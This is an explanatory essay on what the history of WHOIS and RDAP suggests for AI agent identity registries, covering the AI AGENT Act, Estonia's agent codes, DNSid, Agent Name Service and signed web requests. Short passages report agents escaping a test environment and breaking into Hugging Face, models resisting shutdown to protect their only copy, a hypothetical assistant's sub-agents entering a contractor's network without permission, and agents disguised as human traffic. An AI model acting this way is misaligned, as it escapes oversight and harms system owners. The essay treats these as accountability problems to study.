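# A WHOIS for AI agents: what the history of domain registration data predicts for agent identity registries

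## What does a WHOIS lookup do, and what would one for AI agents do?

WHOIS is a lookup service that identifies who is responsible for a domain name or an internet address. According to ICANN's *WHOIS and Registration Data Directory Services*, people have also used the word for the service's technical protocol and for the records themselves. Lawmakers, standards writers and domain companies now propose something similar for AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks by taking actions. A registry would link each agent to the person or organisation answerable for it.

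A computer or service that others can reach over the internet (a host) has an IP address, a number such as 208.80.154.1. Five regional registries hand out blocks of these numbers, and the American Registry for Internet Numbers (ARIN) serves North America. Most hosts also have a domain name, such as wikipedia.org, because people remember names better than numbers. The domain name system translates the name into an address.

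The registrant is the party that holds a domain name, the registrar is the company that sells it, and the registry is the body that keeps the master list for an ending such as .org. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the system, sets the rules on registration data through its contracts with registrars and registries. The registrant's contract is with the registrar, according to ICANN's *Information for Domain Name Registrants*. These arrangements apply to "generic" domains such as .com and .org, while country domains such as .uk follow their own rules.

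### Looking up a domain and an address

When someone registers a generic domain, ICANN's *Registration Data Policy* (2026) obliges the registrar to collect a name, postal address, telephone number and email address. Naming an organisation is optional. A lookup returns part of that data, along with details that the registrar adds. In spring 2026, a query for wikipedia.org through dns.tools' *RDAP Lookup*, a free web tool, produced this:

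| Field | Reply for wikipedia.org | What an asker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar | MarkMonitor Inc., with a telephone number for abuse reports | Report a domain used for phishing or malware |
| Registrant organisation | Wikimedia Foundation, Inc., United States | Learn whom to warn, or whom to name in a legal complaint |
| Registrant name, street, city, telephone, email | "Redacted for privacy" | Contact the holder directly, where the data is public |
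| Name servers | Three, all under wikimedia.org | Look for other domains that depend on the same servers |
| Dates | Created January 2001, updated December 2025, expires January 2027 | Check whether a suspicious domain is new or recently changed |

Whom to contact depends on what went wrong. M3AAWG's *Using Generic Top Level Domain Registration Information (WHOIS Data) in Anti-Abuse Operations* (2016), a short guide from an industry group that fights spam and malware, distinguishes two cases. If somebody registered a domain to run a phishing site, the report should go to the registrar. If an attacker broke into an honest site and planted a phishing page there, the report should go to the registrant, who probably does not know about the page and is best placed to delete it and secure the server. Trademark owners also use the record to find the name and postal address they need for court papers.

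M3AAWG wrote that guide when anyone could read the contact fields. Registrars stopped publishing most personal details in 2018, which is why much of the Wikipedia record is blank. Under the current policy, a registrar that withholds an email address must publish a web form or a stand-in address instead.

Address lookups work much the same way, but the asker starts from a number, usually one found in a server log. For the block of 1,024 addresses from 208.80.152.0 to 208.80.155.255, ARIN returns the network name WIKIMEDIA, the Wikimedia Foundation as holder and a registration date of 23 July 2007. A linked record adds the foundation's street address in San Francisco. RIPE NCC's *Routing information (RIS)*, a tool from ARIN's European counterpart, gives an email address for abuse reports about Wikimedia's network, with a warning that a report might not reach the right person. An engineer who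 sees faulty or hostile traffic from one of those addresses can therefore find somewhere to report it without knowing anything else about the sender.

### From ARPANET directory to RDAP

WHOIS is older than domain names. *NICNAME/WHOIS* (Harrenstien and White, 1982) described it as a directory for ARPANET, the US defence research network from which the internet grew. The Defense Communications Agency asked everyone with an account who could send traffic across the network to register a name, postal address, telephone number and mailbox. A query for "dyer" returned four people of that name, each with a mailbox and a telephone number. The replies were plain text for people to read, and the protocol included no way to check who was asking.

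The successor to WHOIS is the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards, approved in March 2015. RDAP sends replies over the web in a fixed format that software can read, and it lets a registry or registrar show different data to different users. ICANN (2025) declared it the definitive source of registration information for generic domains from 28 January 2025, when all generic registrars and most generic registries were no longer contractually required to run WHOIS.

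Monthly WHOIS queries then fell from about 122 billion in January 2025 to 49 billion in August, while RDAP queries rose from 7 billion to 65 billion, passing WHOIS in June, according to IETF's *The current state of RDAP* (2026). Programs send most of these queries. ICANN's own lookup page, the one a person would use, gets around 1.5 million views a month. The switch is incomplete because country domains have no common duty to adopt RDAP. The .uk registry will keep the old protocol until 9 February 2027, and Nominet's *How to use RDAP to replace WHOIS and WHOIS2 protocols* predicts that the word WHOIS will stay in use after the protocol is gone. People already commonly use the word for both protocols.

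### Agents and the parties behind them

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines agency as the extent to which a system acts directly in the world, toward long-range goals, with little human direction. Software that can plan and book a holiday has a good deal more agency than an image classifier, which has hardly any.

Suppose a small bakery sets up an agent to buy its supplies. Each week the agent compares prices on wholesalers' websites, fills in order forms and pays. The bakery is the *operator*, the party that deploys the agent and is answerable for it. The manager who types in the budget is the *user*. The bakery rents the underlying AI model from a large AI company, the *model provider*, through a paid interface (an API). In a one-person business the operator and user are the same, and an AI company that runs an agent on its own model for its own purposes is both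 operator and model provider.

Splits like the bakery's are normal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. It also notes that when a business builds its agent on a software company's platform, neither side can fully see or control what the other contributed.

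Chan and his co-authors write mostly about the "deployer", a term that can mislead here. It means the organisation that runs an AI system and serves it to users, and their examples from 2024 are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In the bakery's case, the deployer is the model provider or a software vendor, and the bakery is a user. An identifier that names only the deployer would lead a complainant to a company that may be able to switch the agent off but did not instruct it to buy flour.

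### The case for agent identifiers

*Visibility into AI Agents* describes an agent identifier as a mark on an agent's outputs that indicates whether an agent is involved in an interaction and, in more specific versions, which one. The identifier could be an extra line in the header of a web request or a watermark on an image. Chan and colleagues would attach an "agent card" that lists test results for the underlying system, the agent's own tools and permissions, and the parties who built, deployed and used it. A regulator who received reports of a financial scam could match the identifier on the transactions to a card, then ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

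A companion paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), proposes an ID made up of an identifier (a unique string of characters) and attributes (any information about the thing identified). The ID belongs to an *instance*, which is roughly one user's continuous session with a system, and not to the product as a whole. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which belongs to one particular Boeing 747 and leads to that plane's maintenance history. Two instances of the same product can behave quite differently, because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them, so the product's name is not enough to resolve a complaint. For a basic version, the paper suggests three attributes: the system's technical documentation, a database of past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created.

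They argue that such IDs would meet three needs.

One use of a lookup for AI agents is deciding whether to trust a system. Someone about to send sensitive information to another person's agent would like to know that no third party has inserted malicious instructions into it. An auditor could check the agent's history and add a certificate to its ID.

Agent IDs could also help police work out whom to investigate. In a scenario from Chan and colleagues, a user sets an agent to making scam telephone calls, and it starts sub-agents with several deployers. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could probably find the user by tracing IP addresses, and that the ID might only save time. They add that a scammer could pick a deployer that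 issues no IDs, unless telephone companies refuse to connect agents without one.

The last need is to find someone who can shut a system down. For example, an agent that gathers recommendations for its user might malfunction and start to spam forums and overload websites. Each site can block the agent, but it continues on other sites. If all the sites see the same ID, their complaints reach one deployer, who can stop the agent everywhere.

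These are thought experiments, not trials, and the recommendation that follows from them is only for limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, with services still open to agents that carry no ID. The thought experiments also rely on an agent ID for more than anyone expects from WHOIS. A domain record helps people find a responsible party but has never certified that a domain is safe, though a very recent creation date can be informative to a suspicious reader.

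### What a hotel can find out

Suppose an unknown server probes a small hotel's network for weak points. The hotel's log contains the server's IP address, and a WHOIS lookup returns the holder of the address block and usually an abuse contact. The holder may be a hosting company that rented the server to somebody else, but if it keeps customer records, it can work out which customer had the address at the time.

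On Tuesday an agent floods the hotel's booking form with reservations that nobody will honour. The log again contains an address. If the agent works through a browser on its operator's laptop, the address belongs to a broadband company, and the software label sent with each request looks like that of ordinary Chrome. If the agent runs on a model provider's machines, the lookup may lead to the provider. *IP Whois*, a web tool that reproduces ARIN's records, shows what such a result might look like. For one block of 1,024 addresses, it lists Amazon as the original holder and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as the company to which Amazon reassigned the block in June 2024. RIPE NCC's *Prefix Overview* lists an Anthropic mailbox as the abuse contact. Even if both records are accurate, the hotel could not use them to identify a customer whose agent sent requests from that block.

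Most agents don't identify themselves in other ways either. Staufer and colleagues found that the makers of only 7 of the 30 agents in the index publish both a stable software label and the agent's IP address ranges, which a website can use to recognise it. Six agents used Chrome-like labels and home or local IP addresses, which make their traffic look human. For 21, the researchers found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm that a request came from that product. The hotel still can't use the signature to identify which customer wanted the rooms.

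### Four tests

A lookup helps the hotel only if the record exists, the record is accurate, the hotel can get it, and finding it leads to some action.

Registering a domain creates its record, because nobody can get a .com name without a registrar that collects the holder's details. A bakery can start using an AI agent without any such step. A registry would have to add one, and would also need the agent to present its identifier in each interaction. Otherwise, a hotel dealing with the bakery's agent would have nothing to look up.

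Ensuring that records are accurate is harder for agents than for domains, because an agent's record can be wrong in two ways. The operator may have given false details, as a domain registrant can. Or the details may be correct but belong to a different agent. Chan and colleagues list attackers who alter an ID in transit, forge a new one, or attach somebody else's genuine ID to their own agent. *Binding*, the technical proof that an action came from the agent that the identifier names, defends against the second kind of error but not the first. An ID with a valid signature can still name a company that doesn't exist, and Chan and colleagues leave the accuracy of an ID's attributes out of their analysis.

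Access depends on who is asking. MarkMonitor has to collect the data for the blank fields in Wikipedia's record, but the public cannot see it. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that if an ID includes the user's identity, it may be appropriate to show it only to government authorities. In that case, the police could learn who flooded the hotel's booking form, but the hotel could not.

Even a correct abuse address is of little use if nobody reads the mail sent to it. Chan and colleagues concede that a deployer might not respond when websites report a malfunctioning agent.

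## What registries of AI agents exist or are proposed?

Lawmakers and domain companies disagree about what a registry of AI agents should list. A bill in the US Senate would register the companies that supply agents to consumers. Estonia's government wants people to be able to register a code for an agent that acts for them. DNSid, a technical proposal from the domain industry, would give each agent a domain name and a record of the domain holder responsible for it. GoDaddy, a large domain registrar, already issues identities to agents under a scheme called Agent Name Service.

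### The US AI AGENT Act

Mark Warner, a Democratic U.S. senator from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee (*AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The introduced version, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) has summarised, has the same main parts as the draft.

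Senator Warner's bill is mostly about competition. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, suggests that independent agents could help people find the best deals and get around manipulative web design. Large platforms would have to give other companies' agents access on the same terms as human users. In return, those companies would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator.

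The June draft applies to a "custodial user agent", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on their behalf. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The bakery's agent would need a registered provider to buy flour through a large online marketplace, but not from a regional wholesaler's website.

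*A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Warner's office, describes the result as a "registry of trusted, secure AI agents." Under the June draft, however, it is providers who register, and a provider is anyone who operates or offers such agents. A company with a million agents in use would apparently need only one entry. If the bakery subscribes to a ready-made shopping agent, the registry will name the software company, not the bakery.

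If the bakery builds its own agent, it would have to register itself, because the Senate's June draft counts a user who runs an agent on their own behalf as a provider. It would also take on the same legal duties as a large software company. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the introduced bill as assuming that consumers will get their agents from someone else, so Warner may not have been thinking of businesses that build their own.

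#### Who checks the entries

The June draft would let the FTC accept self-attestation, in which a provider declares that it meets the requirements. The FTC or an outside certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't make agents wait for that evaluation, so a provider that lied could have access to platforms for about six months before anyone checked.

Certifiers would have to publish standards and periodically assess whether agents meet them. A certifier could not belong to a single provider or platform, or get most of its revenue from one, but it could get all of its revenue from providers as a group. Certification would create a presumption, rebuttable with evidence, that a provider complies with the law.

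Those duties go well beyond providing accurate contact details. An agent would have to protect the user's data, follow the user's instructions and avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense. It could not use the data for advertising or hand its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. The FTC could deregister a provider if it or its agents broke these rules. The June draft would count each affected user as a separate violation, so a fault in a popular agent could lead to very large fines.

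The FTC's list would be closer to a licensing register than to WHOIS, because a listed provider would have accepted certain obligations and could be removed.

#### What happens to unregistered agents

Large platforms could refuse an agent if its provider has not registered, if it repeatedly helps with fraud, or if its user has withdrawn consent. The June draft uses "may" in each case, so a platform could still admit an unregistered agent.

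A platform could also set its own security standards. If it turned an agent away under those standards, it would have to tell the provider why and report the denial to the FTC. The June draft would give the provider a right to appeal to the FTC and 14 days to fix the problem, though the 14-day figure is still in brackets. These rules are meant to stop platforms from using security as an excuse to exclude competitors.

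An unregistered agent might avoid these requirements by using the ordinary website. The introduced bill has agents connect through a separate interface, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. Staufer and colleagues found that some widely used agents already send traffic that looks like Chrome on a home connection. A platform that cannot tell such an agent from its user cannot refuse it for being unregistered.

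#### Who could look up a provider

The June draft does not provide for public searches of the registry. It requires the FTC to publish platforms' security standards and reports of denied access, after removing personal and commercially sensitive details. It also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government standards agency, to identify ways of verifying an agent's identity and registration status. Platforms' software could therefore probably check whether an agent has a registered provider, even if the FTC offers no search page.

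The June draft requires that a platform be able to verify a request made on a user's behalf, but it doesn't require the registry to hold the user's name. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, went further than the draft's text when it reported that people could use the registry to establish human ownership of agents.

The June draft would do little for the small hotel with the flooded booking form. It orders the FTC to set up a complaints procedure for users, large platforms and agents, and the hotel is none of these. Agents would have to record their actions in real time, but only the user would have a right to see the records. If the false bookings came through a large travel platform, the platform could complain and cut off the agent, but the bill would not apply to bookings made through the hotel's own website.

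The bill also does not allocate losses between the user, the seller, the platform and the provider when something goes wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected.

To promote the bill, Warner cited a recent attack that the registry would not have covered. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. The evaluation group METR found that around 700 agents carried out the attack. They were not acting for consumers and did not ask Hugging Face for access, so there would have been no reason to list them in a registry of consumer agents.

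### Estonia's agent codes

On 16 June 2026, Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved an advisory council's proposal to give AI agents a "personal identification code". According to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), the plan was to specify what each agent may do, such as only viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or acting within a financial limit. Estonia has a head start on identity because its residents already use state-issued digital identities to sign documents and deal with public services.

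Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, writes in *Built for Delegation* (2026) that Estonia aims to extend its existing system for delegating authority to cover AI agents that act for users. The person would still hold the rights and obligations. Ilves says that some coverage misread the plan as giving software legal rights.

Estonia's plan had narrowed by autumn. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the government first wanted to let both people and companies register agents, with several agents for each person. The narrower draft allows only individuals to register, with one agent each. A shared register would store the code and link it to the person, so that authorities could check on whose behalf an agent acts. The government would see how this works before considering further steps.

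If the bakery is a company, its agent therefore could not be registered at first. With a limit of one agent per person, the code would also work less like a serial number for software and more like a second identity number that marks an action as automated. It would not help an investigator compare the records of two agents belonging to the same person, because only one of them would have a code.

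That may be enough for the government's main purpose. The code should make it possible to tell whether a person or their agent performed an action, according to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), a report in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости. The government also wants agents' actions to be safe, controllable and tied to a specific person.

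#### What could an entry prove?

The government allowed 12 days for consultation on the draft. Practitioners, public bodies and lawyers criticised it, the same newspaper reported in *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). The data protection regulator questioned what an entry in the register could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent's leash in the receiving system*. Cybernetica, a technology company that helped build Estonia's digital state, also raised doubts. Other experts warned that the register could create security risks and fail to achieve its aims.

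I think the regulator's question is a good one.

An entry would show that a person obtained a code. To show that a particular booking came from that person's agent, the agent would have to present the code with some proof that a thief could not copy. To show that the person wanted the booking, the service would also need a record of what they had allowed the agent to do. Teige (2026), in *Estonia's Code for AI*, also sees it as harder to establish who authorised an action than to recognise that software performed it.

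Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs and industry, has defended the plan by pointing out that agents already read email, review bank balances and buy flights, and that users sometimes give them credit card details. She argues that such risks show why the state should regulate agents. Her argument doesn't quite answer the critics, because a code in a state register doesn't protect a card number the user has already given the agent.

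The cabinet approved the bill, an amendment to the Public Information Act, on 12 November 2026. Registration would be optional, and agents without a code would remain legal. The bill's effect would depend on whether banks, shops and public services start to ask for the code.

### DNSid

*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) proposes using cryptography to address the question about proof. Each agent would get a domain name and publish a short record in the domain name system. Naveed Ihsanullah works for Identity Digital, which runs the registries for many domain endings. The proposal is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. The IETF has not adopted it, and the current version expires on 31 December 2026.

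DNSid resembles a method that email providers already use. A company can publish a record under its domain that lets others check whether a message really came from it. DNSid would do the same for agents without changing the domain name system.

#### The record

Suppose that the bakery owns bakery.example and names its purchasing agent flour.bakery.example. The bakery would publish a line of text with these main fields:

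| Field | Entry for the bakery's agent | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| gi | bakery.example | Names the domain whose holder answers for the agent |
| ek | Web address of the bakery's public keys | Lets others check the bakery's signature |
| ku | Web address of the agent's public keys | Lets others check that they are dealing with the agent |
| su | Web address of a status service | Reports whether the identity is still valid |
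| lr | Reference to an entry in a log | Leads to the history of the identity |
| sg | The bakery's signature on the record | Reveals any alteration |

DNSid gives the bakery and the agent separate key pairs. Each pair has a private key for signing messages and a public key that lets anyone who has it check the signatures. The bakery uses its key to sign the record and to revoke the agent's identity. The agent uses its own key in daily work, for example to sign an order.

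Keeping the agent's key separate from the bakery's limits the damage from a theft. A thief who has the agent's private key can place orders in its name but cannot sign a new record for the bakery, and the bakery can still revoke the agent's identity. The bakery cannot use its own key to sign messages as the agent.

#### Checking an order

A wholesaler receives an order for 400 kilograms of flour from software that gives its name as flour.bakery.example. The wholesaler's system could check it like this:

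1. It looks up the DNSid record for that name. If it finds no record, more than one, or a record with a required field missing, the check fails.
2. It reads that bakery.example is the accountable domain and confirms that the agent's name falls under it.
3. It downloads the bakery's public keys and checks the signature on the record. The keys must be on bakery.example or a host beneath it, so a stranger cannot simply name the bakery and supply their own keys.
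4. It downloads the agent's public key and sends the software a challenge. Only software with the agent's private key can sign the correct response.
5. It finds the log entry that created the identity and confirms that both the bakery's key and the agent's key signed it.
6. It asks the status service whether the identity is still valid.

If all this succeeds, the wholesaler knows that the software it is dealing with holds the agent's key, and that whoever controls bakery.example has accepted responsibility for the agent. A plain list of names lacks this binding, which is also stronger evidence than an IP address.

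The wholesaler still doesn't know who controls bakery.example. A fraudster could register a similar name, such as bakery-orders.example, and pass every step with it. Ihsanullah explicitly leaves it to other systems to judge whether the accountable party is trustworthy or legally qualified. To find the company or person behind the name, the wholesaler would have to look up the domain's registration data, which may be false or withheld.

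#### Revocation and history

Computers can keep a temporary copy of a domain record after its owner changes it. Ihsanullah recommends keeping these copies only briefly, so that revocations spread quickly, and uses 300 seconds in an example. An operator can also set a maximum age for an agent's key, from 24 hours to 90 days, after which others must reject it.

The accountable party holds the power to revoke an agent's identity. That works if the bakery discovers that an attacker has hijacked its agent. It is much less useful if the bakery is run by a scammer, who has no reason to revoke a profitable agent's identity. A victim would have to persuade the registrar or registry to act against the domain, as with a phishing site today.

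The log addresses a weakness of ordinary domain records, which describe only the present. Suppose the bakery closes in 2027, a stranger buys its domain, and in 2028 an auditor wants to know who was responsible for an order from 2026. The current domain record would lead to the stranger, but the log would show which keys were valid in 2026, whether anyone had revoked the agent's identity by then, and when the keys changed.

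This works only if nobody can rewrite old entries unnoticed. The log could be a blockchain or a system like the public logs of website security certificates, and any party could run it. It would not have to be public, so an outsider might be unable to read the history. Even a perfect log of domains and keys would not include the name of the person who held the domain in 2026, so the auditor would need old registration data to find it.

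#### Pseudonymity with pierceability

Some operators don't want their agents to reveal who runs them. A company researching a takeover, for example, may not want a rival to know that it is reading the rival's website. DNSid would let the company register a meaningless domain, such as agent-7f3a9c2b.example, and name it as the accountable domain too. Other parties could then recognise the agent from one visit to the next without learning who runs it.

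Ihsanullah calls this "pseudonymity with pierceability". The name hides the operator from casual observers, but someone with sufficient grounds can find out who it is through the registrar, the registry or a court. The protection is strongest when each agent has its own registered domain, because observers can link agents that share one. Domain companies would also benefit from this arrangement, since they could sell a domain for every agent.

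Ihsanullah wants any system to be able to verify who is accountable for an agent without relying on a central registry. Meaningless domains are in some tension with that aim, because outsiders can verify only that some domain holder is accountable and must rely on a registrar to learn which person or company that is. If the hotel traced its false bookings to agent-7f3a9c2b.example, it would be in the same position as someone who complains about a website with hidden registration details. If those details were also false, the hotel would get a false name from the registrar.

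When an agent runs on a shared platform, DNSid treats the platform as the accountable party and relies on the platform's internal records to show which user was responsible. The hotel would then learn the platform's domain but not who the customer was, much as an IP address lookup now identifies a hosting company and not its customer.

DNSid doesn't require operators to publish a record or websites to ask for one. An agent without a record would face no consequence unless enough websites turned it away.

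### Agent Name Service and company identifiers

Agent Name Service began in 2025 as a proposal for a directory where agents could find each other. An agent that needs a contract translated, for instance, could ask for one that translates contracts and receive that agent's address and a certificate, a signed file that ties a name to a public key. DNSid, by contrast, does not help anyone discover agents.

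In GoDaddy's version, an applicant proves control of a domain name and gets a certificate for the agent. Revoking the certificate ends the agent's identity. Most website certificates rely on a similar check, which confirms that someone controls a domain but not who they are. The directory can help an agent find the right counterpart and avoid impostors, but a person with a complaint would again need the domain's registration data.

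The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a system that identifies companies by 20-character codes. Banks use the codes to identify the parties to financial trades. Approved issuers check a company's details against sources such as national business registers, and anyone can search the resulting database. GLEIF's verifiable identifier, the vLEI, is a digitally signed version of this code. A company could use it to give its agent a credential, which would let the wholesaler confirm that the agent acts for a real company.

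This would fill the gap that DNSid and Agent Name Service leave, at least for businesses that apply and renew. Private individuals who use a shopping agent cannot get such a code. The two approaches could also be combined, since Ihsanullah allows for later versions of DNSid that name an entry in an outside registry instead of a domain.

The table compares the schemes. The entries for the US bill follow the June draft where the summary of the introduced version gives no detail.

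| Scheme | What it registers | Who registers | Who checks | Who may look it up | What happens to the unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI AGENT Act (bill) | Providers of consumer agents | The provider, including a user who runs their own agent | The FTC or a certifier, within 180 days; self-attestation possible | No provision for public search; standards would let platforms verify status | Large platforms may refuse them |
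| Estonia's agent code (bill) | One code for each person's agent | Individuals only, at first | The state links the code to a person | Authorities | No ban; registration is optional |
| DNSid (internet draft) | An agent's domain name, keys and accountable domain | The domain holder | Whoever deals with the agent checks signatures; nobody checks legal identity | Anyone with access to the record, though the log may be private | Websites may ignore or refuse them |
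| Agent Name Service (GoDaddy's version is live) | An agent's name and certificate | A party that controls a domain | GoDaddy checks control of the domain | Agents and services that use the directory | Harder to find through the directory |
| GLEIF's vLEI (in use for companies) | Legal entities, which can give credentials to agents | The company | Approved issuers check official records | Anyone can search the company database | Business partners may ask for other proof |

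## How do AI agents differ from the hosts that WHOIS records?

A host needs an IP address, and a regional registry creates a record whenever it hands out a block of addresses. An investigator who starts from a working address will therefore nearly always find an entry, even if it names only a hosting company.

An AI agent doesn't need an identifier of its own to operate. It runs on a computer whose address may appear in the logs of a site it visits, such as a hotel's, but that address identifies only the computer. One computer can run hundreds of agents, and an agent can move between computers or use several at once.

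### Agents that nobody has to register

A registry could cover many agents if model providers gave an identifier to every agent that used their models. This wouldn't work for open-weight models, because anyone with suitable hardware can download one and run an agent on it without opening an account. The maker could train the model to identify itself, but users can undo that training. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a copy of one of OpenAI's open models from which users had removed most of the safeguards.

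Some organisations don't know that they operate AI agents. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) believe that people in most organisations now use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge, but they give no figures. A company can't register agents it doesn't know about. Citing research that Anthropic published in October 2026, they also warn that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Such a copy might have no operator.

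Websites could try to refuse any agent without an identifier, but some agents pass for human visitors. The rule would mostly turn away agents that disclose that they are agents, unless the site also made people prove they are human.

### How many agents are there?

Generic domain registrations run for at least a year, and Wikimedia has held its address block since 2007. An agent may exist for only the few minutes it takes to compare flour prices. Its operator can pause it, save its memory and start two agents from the saved copy, each with an equal claim to be the original. An agent can also start other agents. Arbel and his co-authors cite Kimi K2.5, a model whose developer reports that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task.

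If a registry gives each of these agents an entry, most entries will be out of date before anyone looks them up. If it gives one entry to the whole product, millions of agents with different users will share it.

*How to Count AIs*, by two law professors and a philosopher, opens with a story set in 2030. A householder accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up the home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-weight agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because one or more of these agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent named in the log.

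Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that an investigator might want to establish. "Thin" identity links an action to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity sorts AI software into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the unit itself. They want both because owners can't foresee or supervise everything an agent does. Similarly, the law punishes an employee who commits murder, whether or not the employer was also at fault.

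A penalty has to fall on whatever has the goals. In the article's example of identical twins, Anna gets the blame for everything she or Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, the law has to punish both. Copies of an AI agent might resemble either pair, and it is hard to tell which from the outside. There is some evidence that copies matter to current models. When Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told models that a computer held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often.

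WHOIS provides only thin identity, and often not even that. It has never included a count of hosts. Wikimedia's 1,024 addresses share a single record, which stays the same whether 10 computers use them or 1,000. A registry of *operators* could likewise leave out the number of agents. Counting becomes a problem when a registry has to list the agents themselves, or when someone wants to stop one agent without stopping the operator's others.

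### A company for a group of agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, that people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued. A national registry would list its number, its owners and its public keys.

Suppose the bakery sets up an A-corp with $5,000 and gives the private key to its purchasing agent. On Monday the agent starts 20 sub-agents and gives each a token, which is a signed permission with limits. One sub-agent may only read price lists, while another may spend up to $100. A wholesaler can check a token against the registry in a fraction of a second. On Tuesday all 20 sub-agents are gone, but the registry entry hasn't changed. The law would treat everything done with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act, so the bakery couldn't avoid paying a bill by arguing that a sub-agent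 had exceeded its instructions.

This is a good answer for thin identity. The wholesaler doesn't have to know how many agents there were or whether Monday's agent is "the same" as Tuesday's. The signed tokens also record who gave permission to whom.

The article's argument for thick identity is more speculative. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and an A-corp that loses lawsuits loses both. Its AI managers should therefore guard the keys and give wide powers only to agents that share their goals. On this argument, A-corps that get this wrong will go bankrupt, and the survivors will behave like single agents with coherent aims. The prediction rests on an analogy with ordinary firms, but some firms do a great deal of damage before these same pressures make them fail. A lookup doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right.

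It does depend on whether agents join. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary registration to fall short, for four reasons:

- A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its credentials.
- A deceptive agent may present false ones.
- Some customers and platforms, such as money launderers, prefer anonymity.
- Others would rather not ask, because checking costs money and ignorance can be a defence.

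They would eventually require agents that act in public to register, and businesses to check the agents' credentials. A business that didn't check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. They also expect unregistered agents to have trouble buying computing power, since sellers would prefer customers they can sue.

That last expectation looks weak. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer already has the computing power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need to buy any, because they ran on OpenAI's systems and also used other people's accounts.

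Suing an A-corp may also recover little money. Its owners would have limited liability by default, so the hotel might win a judgment against a company that has only $50. Courts could hold the owners liable if they had underfunded the A-corp or used it for fraud, but that means a second legal fight. It isn't clear that the hotel could look up the owners. The article calls for changes in ownership to be publicly recorded, but also suggests that a credential need not reveal the owner in ordinary dealings.

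### Proving which agent sent a request

A visitor to a website needs a working network address to receive replies, though the address may belong to a relay. But any program can call itself ChatGPT or the bakery's purchasing agent, so a lookup that starts from a name needs proof that the name is genuine.

Web Bot Auth, a working group at the IETF, is developing a way to provide this proof for web requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how automated software can sign the requests it sends. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google. The group has since adopted their proposal as an official draft, and the first version appeared under the same title on 1 September (IETF, 2026).

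Suppose a company sells an AI booking assistant under the domain roomfinder.example. The company creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a standard location on its website. The assistant uses the private key to sign each request it sends to a hotel's server. Under the IETF draft, it also adds a field called Signature-Agent, which shows where to find the public key. The server fetches the key and checks the signature.

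If the check succeeds, the request came from software that holds Roomfinder's key. A rival could copy the assistant's name and software label but couldn't produce the signature. The method also works when the assistant moves to a new machine, which a published list of IP addresses doesn't handle well.

#### What the signature leaves open

As with DNSid, the check ends at a domain name, and the hotel still has to find out who is behind it.

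The hotel also doesn't learn which customer wanted the rooms, because Roomfinder can sign for all its customers with one key. Roomfinder could give each customer a separate key, but websites might then use the keys to track people. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that engineers at an IETF meeting in San Francisco discussed a related confusion in existing standards, which have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. Sub-agents make that distinction harder to ignore.

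A valid signature also doesn't show that anyone authorised the booking. If an attacker tricks the assistant into making false reservations, it will sign them as usual. Flanagan notes that knowing which software sent a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. A service can also confirm that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave that permission. A card deposit might protect the hotel more than a name would.

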